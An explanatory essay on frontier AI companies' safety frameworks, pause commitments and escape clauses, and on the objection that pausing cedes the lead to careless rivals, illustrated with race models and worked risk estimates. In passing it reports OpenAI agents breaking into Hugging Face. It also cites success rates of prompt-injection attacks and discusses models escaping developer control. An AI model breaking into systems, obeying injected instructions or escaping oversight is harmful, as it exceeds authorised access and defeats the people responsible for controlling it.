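# Escape clauses in frontier AI safety commitments, and the objection that pausing hands the lead to careless developers

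## What AI companies promise in their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what such models can do. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, these companies and several others have each published a safety framework, a policy that describes how the company tests its most capable models for severe dangers and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but the same few dangers recur: help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research and so speed up the development of still more capable models.

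In most frameworks, the company promises to pause, meaning to halt or delay a model's training or release, if the model's dangers exceed what its safeguards can handle. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as protection against theft, limits on use, and monitoring. A rival that has made no such promise can get ahead during a pause, so some companies have added escape clauses, which let them depart from the promise under stated conditions. Critics worry that a company could use such a clause too soon or in bad faith.

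### From a test to a pause

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, is about to train a model called Larkspur 3. Before training begins, its staff work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology might use the model's help to make a working pathogen. Larkspur therefore sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used similar thresholds. Larkspur also lists the safeguards it would need at that threshold. Together, these form an if-then commitment. If a model reaches the threshold, the listed safeguards must be in place before work continues.

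Ideally, a commitment has measurable conditions for both the danger and the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies, describes pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator, so that once measured risk passes its limit, the measured effectiveness of the safeguards must reach a matching level. Few companies come near this. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some companies do use numbers. xAI's 2025 framework, for example, would allow deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an in-house biology and chemistry test.

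Larkspur then trains the model and tests it. The testers give it the best tools available and use a version that rarely refuses requests, because a thief or a determined user may get past the usual refusals. In one trial, one group of students plans laboratory work with the model's help, and another group uses only a search engine. Experts rate the first group's plans clearly higher, though they disagree about whether the students could have carried them out. Larkspur cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, so it decides to act as if it had.

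In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported this in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries.

Larkspur now has to prevent both misuse and theft of its model. To prevent misuse, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. To prevent theft, it secures the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, because anyone who copies the file can remove the refusals. A team of hired attackers then tries to break through these protections, and such teams often succeed. Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of one common attack, hiding instructions in the material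 a model reads, at about half when the attacker gets ten attempts.

In Larkspur's case, the attackers extract weapon instructions within a day. The repair will take three months, and the launch is two weeks away. Larkspur must pause the launch until the safeguards hold. If its protection against theft also falls short, it must stop training more capable models too, because a dangerous model could be stolen even before release. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, makes the same distinction in its framework. It restricts release when safeguards against misuse are inadequate, and pauses further development when security is inadequate.

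Not every company promises both. The twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, divide as follows:

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Release and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Release only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
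| Neither | Cohere |

The wording within each row varies a good deal in strength. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment until its safeguards caught up with the risk, while NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Larkspur, the chief executive sets the launch date and decides whether to miss it. Many real companies have a similar arrangement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, including any decision to accept the remaining risk. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers and Amazon to senior leadership, while Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist. At Naver, a South Korean internet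 company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. In all of these cases, the people who would order a pause are employees or board members of the company that would bear the cost.

OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI does not specify how often either body does so.

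Outside reviewers have found the frameworks unclear about who has authority. Stelling and colleagues noted that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing, and that it is often unclear who holds a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, against criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Those criteria are demanding for a young field, and the study graded documents rather than conduct, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the low scores. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a periodic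 grading of AI companies, acknowledged that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked clear decision authority.

Most of this is voluntary. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the following edition of their review, but a company generally writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the document when it likes. Companies often do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face and while a forthcoming model, Astra, was nearing the company's highest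 threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

A policy about a fast-moving technology would soon be useless if nobody could amend it, and a rewrite can make a framework stricter. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. They argued that without a log of changes and reasons, people outside the company cannot easily tell whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. A company can therefore get out of an inconvenient promise by using an escape clause, if it has one, or by amending the promise itself.

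### The Seoul commitments

The plainest form of the promise dates from 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

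The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risk below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the fourth of the eight numbered paragraphs, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below the thresholds. This wording appears in the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

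None of the eight paragraphs in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) makes an exception for what rivals do. As the text is written, a signatory has the same duty even if a competitor races ahead with a dangerous model. The only later changes the government logs on the document's web page are additions to the list of signatories.

The text is looser in other places. It describes the commitments as voluntary and allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Companies should take advice from governments and other trusted bodies, but each sets its own thresholds, which it may base on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the setting in which people will use the model, or "other relevant risk factors". A company could arguably count its rivals' behaviour among those factors, and so use its threshold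 to create an exception that the fourth paragraph does not contain. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but added that they would need regulation alongside them.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, by METR's count, more than double the number at the start of that year. Six signatories had not met even the simplest commitment, to publish a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Four of the six had signed in Seoul, so they had missed the deadline by most of a year. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI on its devices. A developer deciding whether to pause therefore has rivals with no published plan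 to pause, including some that signed the same pledge.

### Baseline and marginal risk

How much a rival's behaviour should matter depends partly on how a company measures risk. Suppose one neighbour in a block of flats props the back door open every night, and burglars get in ten times a year. If another resident leaves the front door unlocked as well, the number rises to eleven. The ten burglaries are the baseline risk, which exists whatever that resident does. The one extra burglary is the marginal risk, the amount his own door adds. If the neighbour starts locking the back door, the baseline risk drops to zero, and the marginal risk from the same unlocked front door rises to ten burglaries a year.

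While both doors are open, each of the two people can truthfully say that locking only his own would prevent just one burglary, even though locking both would prevent eleven.

For AI, the baseline is the danger from all the other systems in the world, and the marginal risk is what one developer's model adds to it. Developers have chosen different baselines. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compared it with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases something dangerous. But if a developer compares its model with whatever is on the market today, every careless release by a competitor makes the developer's model look less harmful. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

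There is still a real argument for the moving baseline. A pause is expensive, and it protects few people if a free model offers the same dangerous help. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download and modify trail the leading closed models by less than a year, so an ability that is new at the frontier may not stay rare for long. The argument is much weaker for the leading developer. If no other system has the ability, nearly all of the risk is marginal, and the leader's restraint makes a large difference.

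Larkspur could face both situations within one pause. At the start, its model is the only one that can help a student make a pathogen. A month later, with the repair still two months away, a competitor that has signed no commitments releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. Larkspur's model is still as dangerous as it was, and the Seoul text still does not permit its release, but releasing it would now add less harm. How should Larkspur's promise account for competitors that have made no such promise?

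## The objection that a careful developer's pause hands the lead to a careless one

Larkspur's managers could argue for launching on time without mentioning money. They might say that if Larkspur stops for three months, the competitor that has signed no commitments, here called Harrow, will become the leading developer, and the public will be in more danger than if Larkspur had carried on. This is the selection-effect objection, which holds that if only careful developers pause, they leave the frontier to less careful ones.

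The objection has four premises:

- Rivals are close enough behind to take the lead during a pause.
- Those rivals are less careful than the developer that pauses.
- The pause does not slow them down.
- How much danger everyone faces depends largely on who leads.

All four are matters of degree. A rival may be slightly or far less careful, and two weeks or two years behind. The objection can therefore be sound for a company one month and unsound a year later.

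People often confuse the selection-effect objection with a simpler worry about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down together, while any developer that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss falls on the company that pauses, whereas the selection-effect objection holds that everyone loses, which lets a company present continuing as a duty to the public. Both are reasons not to pause alone, so outsiders cannot easily tell which one motivates a company that refuses to pause.

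### The 2023 debate on pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

That September, the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), an overview on his blog Astral Codex Ten. They still disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

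The main sceptic was the AI researcher Nora Belrose. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she set aside the ideal pause, a treaty signed by every government that could develop powerful AI, because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. If one or more Western countries paused and the rest did not, she expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to laboratories elsewhere, and governments outside the pause to seek investment in the hope of leaping ahead. She also expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to rent hardware abroad. On this account, a pause would strengthen careless rivals by sending them staff and money.

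Belrose also argued that AI could improve too suddenly after a pause for anyone to correct mistakes, even without a careless rival. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers could use all the better hardware at once when it ended. At the historical rate of one doubling in price-performance every two and a half years, chips would offer sixteen times the performance for the same price after a decade, but only about 7% more after three months, so this argument counts against long pauses far more than short ones.

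Some people who feared AI more than Belrose did shared part of her worry. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked on AI policy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if the choice were his. He was unsure about a "partial pause" because, under weak rules that relied on people's honour, those most worried about the risks might drop out of AI development while the least worried raced ahead, and work on protective measures would fall further behind. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, argued similarly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk, but that a pause in the West alone would have "more ambiguous" effects, since it could push development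 into laxer jurisdictions and let others catch up faster later.

Supporters of a pause mostly wanted a joint one, and few defended one company stopping alone while everyone else continued. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim that a pause should rest on a multilateral agreement among countries and international corporations. So the two sides were closer on the selection effect than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagreed about whether governments could arrange a joint pause and whether one would be good. Belrose thought it would not, because a body strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

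### A model of the race

A decade earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of developers who cut corners to finish first. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

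A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take first the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, a disaster becomes more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

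*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because teams gain little by skimping on safety when ability decides the race.

If every team can see the others' capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, the second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Whether that gamble is worthwhile depends on its enmity, *e*, which is how much it dislikes losing. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/*e* without making the gamble worthwhile for the second team. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

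Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With maximum enmity and a fairly large role for capability (*e* = 1 and μ = 2), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

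Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others. The race is more dangerous when teams have information about capability than when they have none, since a team that can see how close the others are has a reason to cut its precautions. That is awkward for safety frameworks, which ask companies to publish what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to agree to slow down.

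The model supports the selection-effect objection less than the paper's title suggests. It only assumes the premise that the leader alone determines the danger. It also contains no inherently careless developer. Every team has the same values and the same enmity, and a team skimps on safety because of its position in the race. If that is right, Larkspur would also be careless if its lead were narrow, and it may differ less from Harrow than its managers think.

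### How long the lead has to be

A worked example with invented numbers shows when a pause is worth the danger of losing the lead. Larkspur's staff estimate the risk of a catastrophe at 10% if Larkspur leads without having paused, 4% if it leads after a pause, and 20% if Harrow leads. Even without a pause, Harrow has a 0.2 probability of getting ahead. The total risk is then:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

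A pause raises Harrow's probability of leading to some higher number, *q*. The total risk becomes:

(1 − *q*) × 4% + *q* × 20% = 4% + 16% × *q*.

This is below 12% only if *q* is below 0.5. A pause can more than double Harrow's chance of taking the lead and still reduce the total risk, because it makes Larkspur's own leadership much safer.

Whether *q* stays below 0.5 depends largely on Larkspur's lead, which it can only estimate. Suppose the estimate may be wrong by up to five months in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If Larkspur believes it is three months ahead, Harrow is really in front one time in five, which gives the 0.2 above. A three-month pause would use up the whole estimated lead, and Harrow would then get ahead half the time. Other leads give other results for the same three-month pause:

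| Estimated lead | Harrow leads, no pause | Total risk, no pause | Harrow leads, pause | Total risk, pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 14% | 70% | 15.2% |
| 3 months | 20% | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 months | 0% | 10% | 30% | 8.8% |
| 8 months | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

With a one-month lead, the objection is correct and the pause does harm. With a three-month lead, the pause makes no difference, and with an eight-month lead, it removes more than half of the risk.

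The other estimates matter too. If the pause lowered Larkspur's own risk only to 8%, it would be worthwhile only if *q* were below a third. If Harrow were nearly as careful as Larkspur and its leadership carried a risk of 12%, the limit for *q* would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If Harrow's leadership were no more dangerous than Larkspur's without a pause, at 10%, pausing would lower the total risk however likely Harrow was to overtake. A company that uses the objection therefore needs to show that its rival is both close behind and considerably more dangerous.

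### When the developer in second place is dangerous too

So far, we have assumed that only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe. That assumption fits a race in which the first powerful system determines everything that follows, but not the danger in Larkspur's tests, where a student could use either company's model to make a pathogen, regardless of which was slightly better.

Suppose instead that Harrow's system carries a 20% risk whatever Larkspur does, and that Larkspur's own system carries an independent risk of 10%. The world avoids catastrophe only if both systems are safe. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Harrow's system creates a baseline risk of 20%, and Larkspur's adds a marginal risk of 8 percentage points. If Larkspur pauses and cuts its own risk to 4%, the total falls to about 23%. In this case Larkspur does not need to worry about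 who leads, because the pause helps unless it makes Harrow's system more dangerous.

Larkspur's managers would be right to say that others are building such systems anyway, but that accounts only for the 20% risk, not for the 8 points Larkspur would add. Reasoning from marginal risk alone also has the odd consequence that Larkspur would have the least reason to be careful when the world was in the most danger. If Harrow's system carried a 90% risk, for example, Larkspur's would add only one point.

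The two risks may not be independent. If both models would give the same student the same help with the same pathogen, the risks overlap and Larkspur's share could be close to zero. Loss of control is different, because a second model creates a second opportunity for a model to escape its developer's control. So "others are doing it anyway" is a better excuse for releasing help that is already freely available than for training a system that might itself become uncontrollable.

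### Replies to the objection

One reply, already in the table of leads, is that a developer can use part of its lead for safety work if its rivals are too far behind to overtake it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reply to Anthropic. The author imagines the company stopping all work on more capable models for three months, putting everything into safety research, letting outsiders verify the pause, and asking the other companies to join. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might refuse, but the author doubts they could catch up significantly in so short a time.

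Three months may be a long time in AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of task that AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working through a three-month pause would end it with models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. A company can also use the same lead only once. If Larkspur uses its three months on one repair, Harrow will have caught up by the next threshold. Karnofsky thought the right total amount of pausing could be decades, and no company has a lead that long. So the reply justifies a short pause for a specific repair if the company really is ahead, but not a long wait for a scientific breakthrough.

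Other replies deny that rivals would continue at full speed during a pause. Harrow's model will eventually reach the same dangerous ability that stopped Larkspur's, and if Harrow stops there too, Larkspur loses little by having stopped first. Christiano argued, in the discussion below his essay, that by then the leader's experience would have shown what it takes to proceed safely, and that any developer claiming to be the only one to have solved the problem would face extreme scrutiny. But he was picturing international regulation, which would give someone the power to act on that scrutiny. Without it, Harrow can continue. A reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an essay by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, made this point about voluntary frameworks, imagining a rival that ignores them or publishes a vague one of its own. The testing group ARC Evals and Anthropic had already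 written exceptions for reckless rivals into their proposals. The reply therefore works best against rivals that have similar thresholds and keep to them, but the objection is mainly about rivals that don't.

A leader's progress may also speed up its followers, who can read its research, copy its methods, and learn from its successes which approaches are worth funding. This is why Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, want a developer that pauses to stop publishing related research as well. If Harrow moved at half speed while Larkspur stood still, a three-month pause would shorten Larkspur's lead by only a month and a half. If Larkspur's estimated lead were three months, Harrow would then get ahead 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the total risk would fall to 9.6%, below the 12% without a pause. Even Belrose assumed that AI would improve at a "somewhat reduced pace" in countries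 that did not pause. Still, a slower rival continues to close the gap, and it has little left to copy once it has almost caught up.

A pause might persuade governments to slow everyone down. The LessWrong post gives an example from spring 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos because of its hacking abilities. In response, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. The author thinks Anthropic's decision not to publish the model caused more of the stir than the abilities alone. Hubinger believed that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and 20% are charging ahead, because the remedy is obvious. Karnofsky thought even a US-only moratorium would probably be good if it had broad public support, because it would send a strong signal abroad, but he had very little confidence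 in this.

A pause by Larkspur can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to lead to a general one. In the worst case in the table, Larkspur leads by one month and a pause raises the risk from 14% to 15.2%. If a general pause would bring the risk down to 4% whoever leads afterwards, Larkspur should pause when the chance of triggering one is above about 11%. Sceptics doubt that the chance is even that high. One reader of the LessWrong post thought that a company could pause alone only once, and that a global pause was very unlikely to follow. Anthropic's own view, in a passage that Felstead quotes, is that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence on this point, because a company sacrifices almost nothing by signing a letter, and governments may take the greater sacrifice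 of a pause more seriously. Karnofsky also feared that if a pause proved unnecessary, people would decide its advocates had "cried wolf" and would then race faster than before.

The objection holds only if rivals are less careful, and usually the company raising it decides whether they are. Felstead notes that each leading developer might believe itself more careful than its competitors, and each would then conclude that it should keep going. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 about letting "the least cautious actors" catch up, a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *When AI builds itself* (2026) asked, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" Companies do differ, at least in their written frameworks. Anthropic's came first in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, though with a poor score.

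A company that uses this objection to justify not pausing also weakens its own claim to be careful. Much of what makes Larkspur safer than Harrow is its willingness to stop when its safeguards fail. In the example, Larkspur's lead carries a 4% risk if it pauses and a 10% risk if it does not, so not pausing removes more than a third of its 16-point advantage over Harrow.

The remaining premise, that it matters who leads, has attracted less attention. A participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's lead would matter little. If making advanced AI safe only requires an AI capable enough to do the work, any leader will manage it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own system, and if the problem is extremely hard, every leader will fail. The argument leaves out the cases in between, where a developer that takes several extra months succeeds and one that hurries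 does not. A careful leader, and a pause, would do the most good in those cases. The argument also covers only loss of control. A leader with strong protections against misuse could prevent some attacks however hard the control problem turned out to be.

### Pausing together

The most direct answer to the selection effect is for rivals to stop at the same time, so that nobody gains the lead. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described how this could work. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and anything similar, restricts access to similar models already in use, and notifies the other developers, who take the same steps. The developer then investigates the failure and improves its safeguards, and work resumes only when a safety threshold has been reached.

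They described four versions, which differ mainly in who makes sure that the developers comply. Felstead later assessed each version's risk under US antitrust law:

| Version | Who checks and enforces | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | High |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor that tests every developer's models | Intermediate |
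| Legal requirement | A regulator, with fines | Largely absent |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least, where a single developer that stayed out might be enough to cause severe harm. They found the mutual auditor especially promising, because the same tests and thresholds would apply to everyone and the auditor could see whether a developer had really stopped. That version would still depend on developers choosing to join, and they might do so only if their main competitors did too. A binding contract would not guarantee a pause either, because a developer could pay the penalty and continue. A joint scheme also creates a new way to cheat. If several auditors ran different tests, a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

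A joint pause is legally difficult because it looks like an agreement among competitors to withhold products. US courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Felstead doubts that safety would be an adequate defence even in a court that did consider the reasons. The Supreme Court once rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed.

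A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of that problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But a national law binds only the developers within its reach, so the selection-effect objection would then apply to the country that paused. Axios reported that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China.

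## The first emergency clauses: ARC Evals and Anthropic, 2023 to 2025

The people who designed the first safety frameworks expected the selection-effect objection and wrote exceptions to answer it. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals (now METR), which had advised Anthropic, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a guide for developers that wanted to write their own policies. Both documents contained an emergency clause, an escape clause that applies only when another actor creates an extreme and immediate danger.

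The exception mattered because some pauses could be very long. If a model could automate AI research, for example, adequate protection might depend on advances in basic science, and nobody could predict when those would come. ARC Evals suggested that a developer in that position might commit to an indefinite pause, which would outlast any lead it had over its competitors.

### The ARC Evals clause

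Under the model clause, a developer may keep making its models more capable if it believes other developers' work creates an unacceptably high risk and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. Meanwhile, it keeps pressing governments for immediate limits on every developer, including itself. Even then, ARC Evals allowed this only "in some scenarios", which it did not list.

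The requirement that others create an unacceptably high risk guards against commercial excuses. Larkspur could not use the clause merely because Harrow was about to launch a better product. But METR gave no figure for an unacceptable risk and left the judgement to the developer. METR's sample wording for company policies, which Karnofsky (2024) quotes in a footnote to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, is a little more definite. It requires the developer to have "strong reason to think" that others are going ahead with "comparably dangerous" models. Larkspur could at least investigate that by testing whether Harrow's model also helps students make a pathogen.

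A developer must also have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. This guards against a company lobbying against rules and then citing their absence as its reason for continuing. Larkspur would need a record of real effort, such as public support for a bill or an offer to Harrow to pause together. Such efforts take months, so a company that starts two weeks before a launch cannot claim to have exhausted them by launch day. But nobody can say when a company has tried everything, so the condition could be read so strictly that no company could meet it, or so loosely that a few letters would be enough.

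The duty to disclose makes it harder for a company to abandon its commitment quietly. A company invoking the clause must make clear that the catastrophic risks are immediate and that its own systems are among the causes. Admitting this could damage Larkspur. Employees might resign, the board might overrule the chief executive, and a government might order the company to stop. A company whose real motive was revenue would therefore have good reason to keep its promise or look for a less embarrassing way out. However, the clause does not require the company to tell the general public. It says the developer "should be accountable" for its decision, but ARC Evals did not explain to whom or how.

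The remaining duties keep most of the policy in force. The developer must still test its models rigorously and prioritize protective measures. Without the tests, it could not tell how dangerous its models had become or when it could safely return to its original promise. Because the developer must seek limits on everyone, it cannot use the emergency to demand restrictions on its rivals alone. This duty also gives the exception a natural end, because the careless rival loses its advantage once governments restrain all developers.

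The clause does not require the developer to show that continuing would make anyone safer. In the earlier example where both companies' systems were dangerous, Larkspur might reasonably call Harrow's 20% risk unacceptable and might have run out of other ideas, yet continuing would only add to the danger. The phrase "other avenues" implies that continuing is itself a way of preventing harm, but a developer could assume this without showing it.

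METR's policy director later described the clause in a way that closes the gap. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk to security researchers, Painter (2025) said the original idea was for a developer to continue if risks were already intolerably high and "inaction would be worse than action". A company following this version would have to compare the two before choosing. He also included the public among those the company should tell.

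### Karnofsky's looser wording

Karnofsky had worked with METR to define these policies and argue for them in public. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, introduced if-then commitments to newcomers. He raised the same objection about irresponsible developers rushing ahead and suggested that early, voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses". In his example, a company may stop following its commitments if an actor that does not follow them "is close to building more capable models than ours".

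Under this wording, competition alone is enough to invoke the clause. The rival's model does not have to be dangerous, and the company does not have to try anything else first, admit that its work is unsafe, or ask governments to act. The clause also permits more. A developer using the ARC Evals clause may continue making its models more capable but must keep testing them, whereas a company that "may cease adhering" to its commitments could presumably stop testing as well.

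Karnofsky offered this as a one-sentence illustration and pointed readers to METR's fuller wording, so it is unfair to treat it as a finished proposal. He also thought that regulation, and probably international coordination, would need to replace voluntary commitments. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Still, his sentence shows that shortening the clause to its central idea removes much of its protection.

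Karnofsky hoped that companies would not need the exception soon, because a few developers interested in if-then commitments would probably build the next generation's most capable models. If another company, such as a Seoul signatory without a published framework, nearly caught up with them, his condition would be easy to meet. Larkspur could then abandon its framework, even if the rival's model turned out to be harmless.

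Theft can also put a careless actor in the lead. Karnofsky warned that someone who stole a model's weights could run it with few precautions and gain the same advantage as a rival that had ignored the commitments. Strong security therefore protects a careful developer's lead without the need for an escape clause. Painter told security researchers that developers feel pressure to invoke the clause when dangerous abilities arrive before adequate security and safeguards, and that faster progress on security would make this less likely.

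### Anthropic's clause for a rogue actor

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The emergency clause appears in the procedure for amending the policy. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, such as adjusting a test, but it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency.

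Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI would also have to be useful in the defence. Harrow would almost certainly not qualify, because it is a careless but ordinary company, and selling a badly protected model is far from causing an imminent global catastrophe. Being ahead of Anthropic would not have qualified it either.

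Anthropic's clause requires that AI should help in the defence, a condition missing from the ARC Evals clause. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions because its own models could help prevent the catastrophe, so a rogue state's recklessness alone would not be a reason to loosen them.

The words "such as" make the rogue state only one example of an extreme emergency, so Anthropic could have argued that something else was equally grave. It would have needed a strong case, since few people would consider a rival's product launch as serious as the situation in the example.

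Anthropic committed to act only "in consultation with governmental authorities" and to make public, as far as possible, the "compelling case" for acting. Consultation makes sense because a government probably knows much more than an AI company about what a rogue state is doing. But Anthropic did not say which government it would consult, and the commitment did not require that government's consent. Publishing the case would let outsiders judge the decision, though the company could withhold evidence, perhaps for good reason if some of it were secret.

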